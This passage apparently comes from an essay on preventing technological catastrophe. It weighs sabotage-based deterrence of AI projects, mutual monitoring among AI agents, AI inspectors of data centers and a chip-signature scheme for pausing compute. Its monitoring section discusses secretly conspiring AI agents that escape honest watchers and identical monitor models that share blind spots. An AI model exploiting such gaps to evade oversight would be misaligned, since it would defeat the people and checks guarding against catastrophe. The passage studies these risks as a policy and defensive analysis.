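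The state most worried about a project would decide when to sabotage it. Suppose each of five rivals had an independent 10 percent chance per year of wrongly judging a harmless project to be dangerous, and sabotaged the project whenever it did. At least one would then sabotage it in about 41 percent of years. The victim might retaliate, and a government could use the danger as an excuse to attack an ordinary competitor.

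The plan also depends on AI projects staying easy to attack. If software became much more secure, as defensive accelerationists hope, rivals would have to choose between bombing a data center and doing nothing. If training became cheap enough, they would have too many projects to watch. And a state that secretly finished a superintelligence might use it to hide factories underground or in space, where no rival could reach them. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time and push states toward agreements that inspectors can verify. They do not expect it to last for decades, so it is not a permanent defense for a decentralized order.

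### Agents that watch one another

Mutual monitoring spreads the work of inspection among the members. Suppose five randomly chosen agents watch each AI agent, and a tenth of all agents are secretly conspiring. A conspirator escapes honest scrutiny only if all five of its watchers are also conspirators, which has a one in 100,000 chance of happening. But among 100 million agents, ten million would be conspirators, and about 100 of those would have no honest watcher.

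A society could tolerate those 100 conspirators if each could only steal or vandalize. If each could release a pathogen that killed billions, the society would need about eight watchers per agent to bring the expected number of unwatched conspirators down to 0.1. Extra watchers help only if they make different mistakes, and eight copies of the same model might all overlook the same trick.

Agents would also have to spend time watching each other. If watching one agent takes 1 percent of another agent's time, eight watchers per agent would take up 8 percent of everyone's time. Each agent would gain by leaving the work to others, and those that did so would grow faster. The agents could refuse to trade with any that shirked, which would work as long as most of them kept to the rule.

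States are reluctant to let rivals see their secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect a data center's code and commands on site, then report only whether the site was building a prohibited model. Human inspectors could not do this as easily, because they would remember what they saw. But both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI, so they would probably need to examine it together and seal it before it entered the building.

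Watching for threats only helps if the watchers can also stop them. The members could agree in advance to cut off the power and network connections of any agent reported by a set number of watchers. If that number is too low, a few liars can shut down an innocent rival, and if it is too high, the response may come too late.

### One authority for one technology

After the Second World War, most of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb favored proposals, such as the Baruch Plan, to put nuclear energy under international control. The scientists had little influence by then, and the superpowers never agreed. The idea is still attractive because a body that controlled one dangerous technology could leave states free in everything else.

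Buterin outlines such a scheme for AI, to use if liability proved too weak. Manufacturers would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. The hardware would run only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. In an emergency, the bodies could withhold their signatures and cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He thinks a year of urgent preparation could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

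The same signatures would work on every device, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines and keep its own running. But any one of the three bodies could stop every device, on purpose or by mistake. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of failing to sign in a given week, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown within a year would be 79 percent. At 0.1 percent, it would still be about 14 percent. Letting hardware run for a few weeks after a missed signature would prevent most accidental shutdowns, but it would also delay an intentional pause.

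An authority of this kind needs something scarce to control, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium. The authority could do nothing about a bomb made of glass, metal and batteries, and it would lose control of AI if ordinary computers became powerful enough to train dangerous models. Governments also usually exempt armies from safety rules, though Buterin considers armies the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

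These remedies do best against different dangers:

| Remedy | Type-1: destruction is easy | Type-2a: powerful actors gain by attacking | Type-2b: small harms add up | Type-0: nobody expects the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses before weapons | Good if a defense is possible | Mixed, since a shield can help an aggressor | Good if a harmless substitute becomes cheap | Helps if society becomes harder to damage |
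| Mapping | Gives warning, but may guide attackers | May start a race for the weapon | Good, as it can reveal harm early | Good if the danger is on the map |
| Deterrence | Fails against the residual | Good while second-strike forces survive | Fines work within states, less well between them | Only encourages care |
| Mutual monitoring | Good if preparations are slow and visible | Reduces false alarms | Shows who is breaking an agreement | Little help, since the watchers see nothing wrong |
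| Authority over one technology | Good if an ingredient is scarce | Good if the major powers join | Good, as with the gases that damaged the ozone layer | Allows a pause once someone is suspicious |

The remedies in the table are weakest against Type-1 vulnerabilities. None of them would stop a technology that needs no scarce ingredient, leaves no time for detection and has no possible defense, though mapping might persuade researchers to leave it undiscovered for a while.

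### When does cooperation become a singleton?

An authority that licenses one technology is not a singleton if it has no power over taxes, borders or anything else. Even if there were ten such authorities, each with different members and licensing a different technology, nobody would have a general power to overrule everyone else.

A limited authority could become a central one if it can extend its own powers. A body that may ban anything it considers dangerous could start with pathogens, then ban encryption and political movements, since Bostrom counts ideologies as possible black balls. If its members could not refuse or dissolve it, it would be a singleton, however limited its powers were at first. A state that can impose its will on all the others is already close to being a singleton. Bostrom writes that a form of global governance presumably exists then, even if nobody has declared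 it.

Some technologies are so essential that controlling them would give a body power over everyone who depends on them. AI agents could not exist without computers, whereas people could live without nuclear power. In an economy run by such agents, a body that could withhold permission from all industrial hardware could shut down almost every member. The all-or-nothing signatures would stop it from singling out its opponents, but it could still threaten to halt everyone unless they obeyed.

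A shared code that reliably stopped every agent from using a black ball would also be a singleton in the broad sense of the word, even if there were no central body and the power to change the code were spread among millions.

A right to leave would keep the order clearly decentralized, but it would also make protection less durable. Suppose the members vote every ten years on whether to keep their agreement, and each time there is a 99 percent chance that they do. The chance that it lasts for 1,000 years is about 37 percent. If they end the agreement while a permanent vulnerability is still open, they will be exposed again. An agreement that nobody could leave would avoid this, but its members would have given up the independence it was meant to protect.
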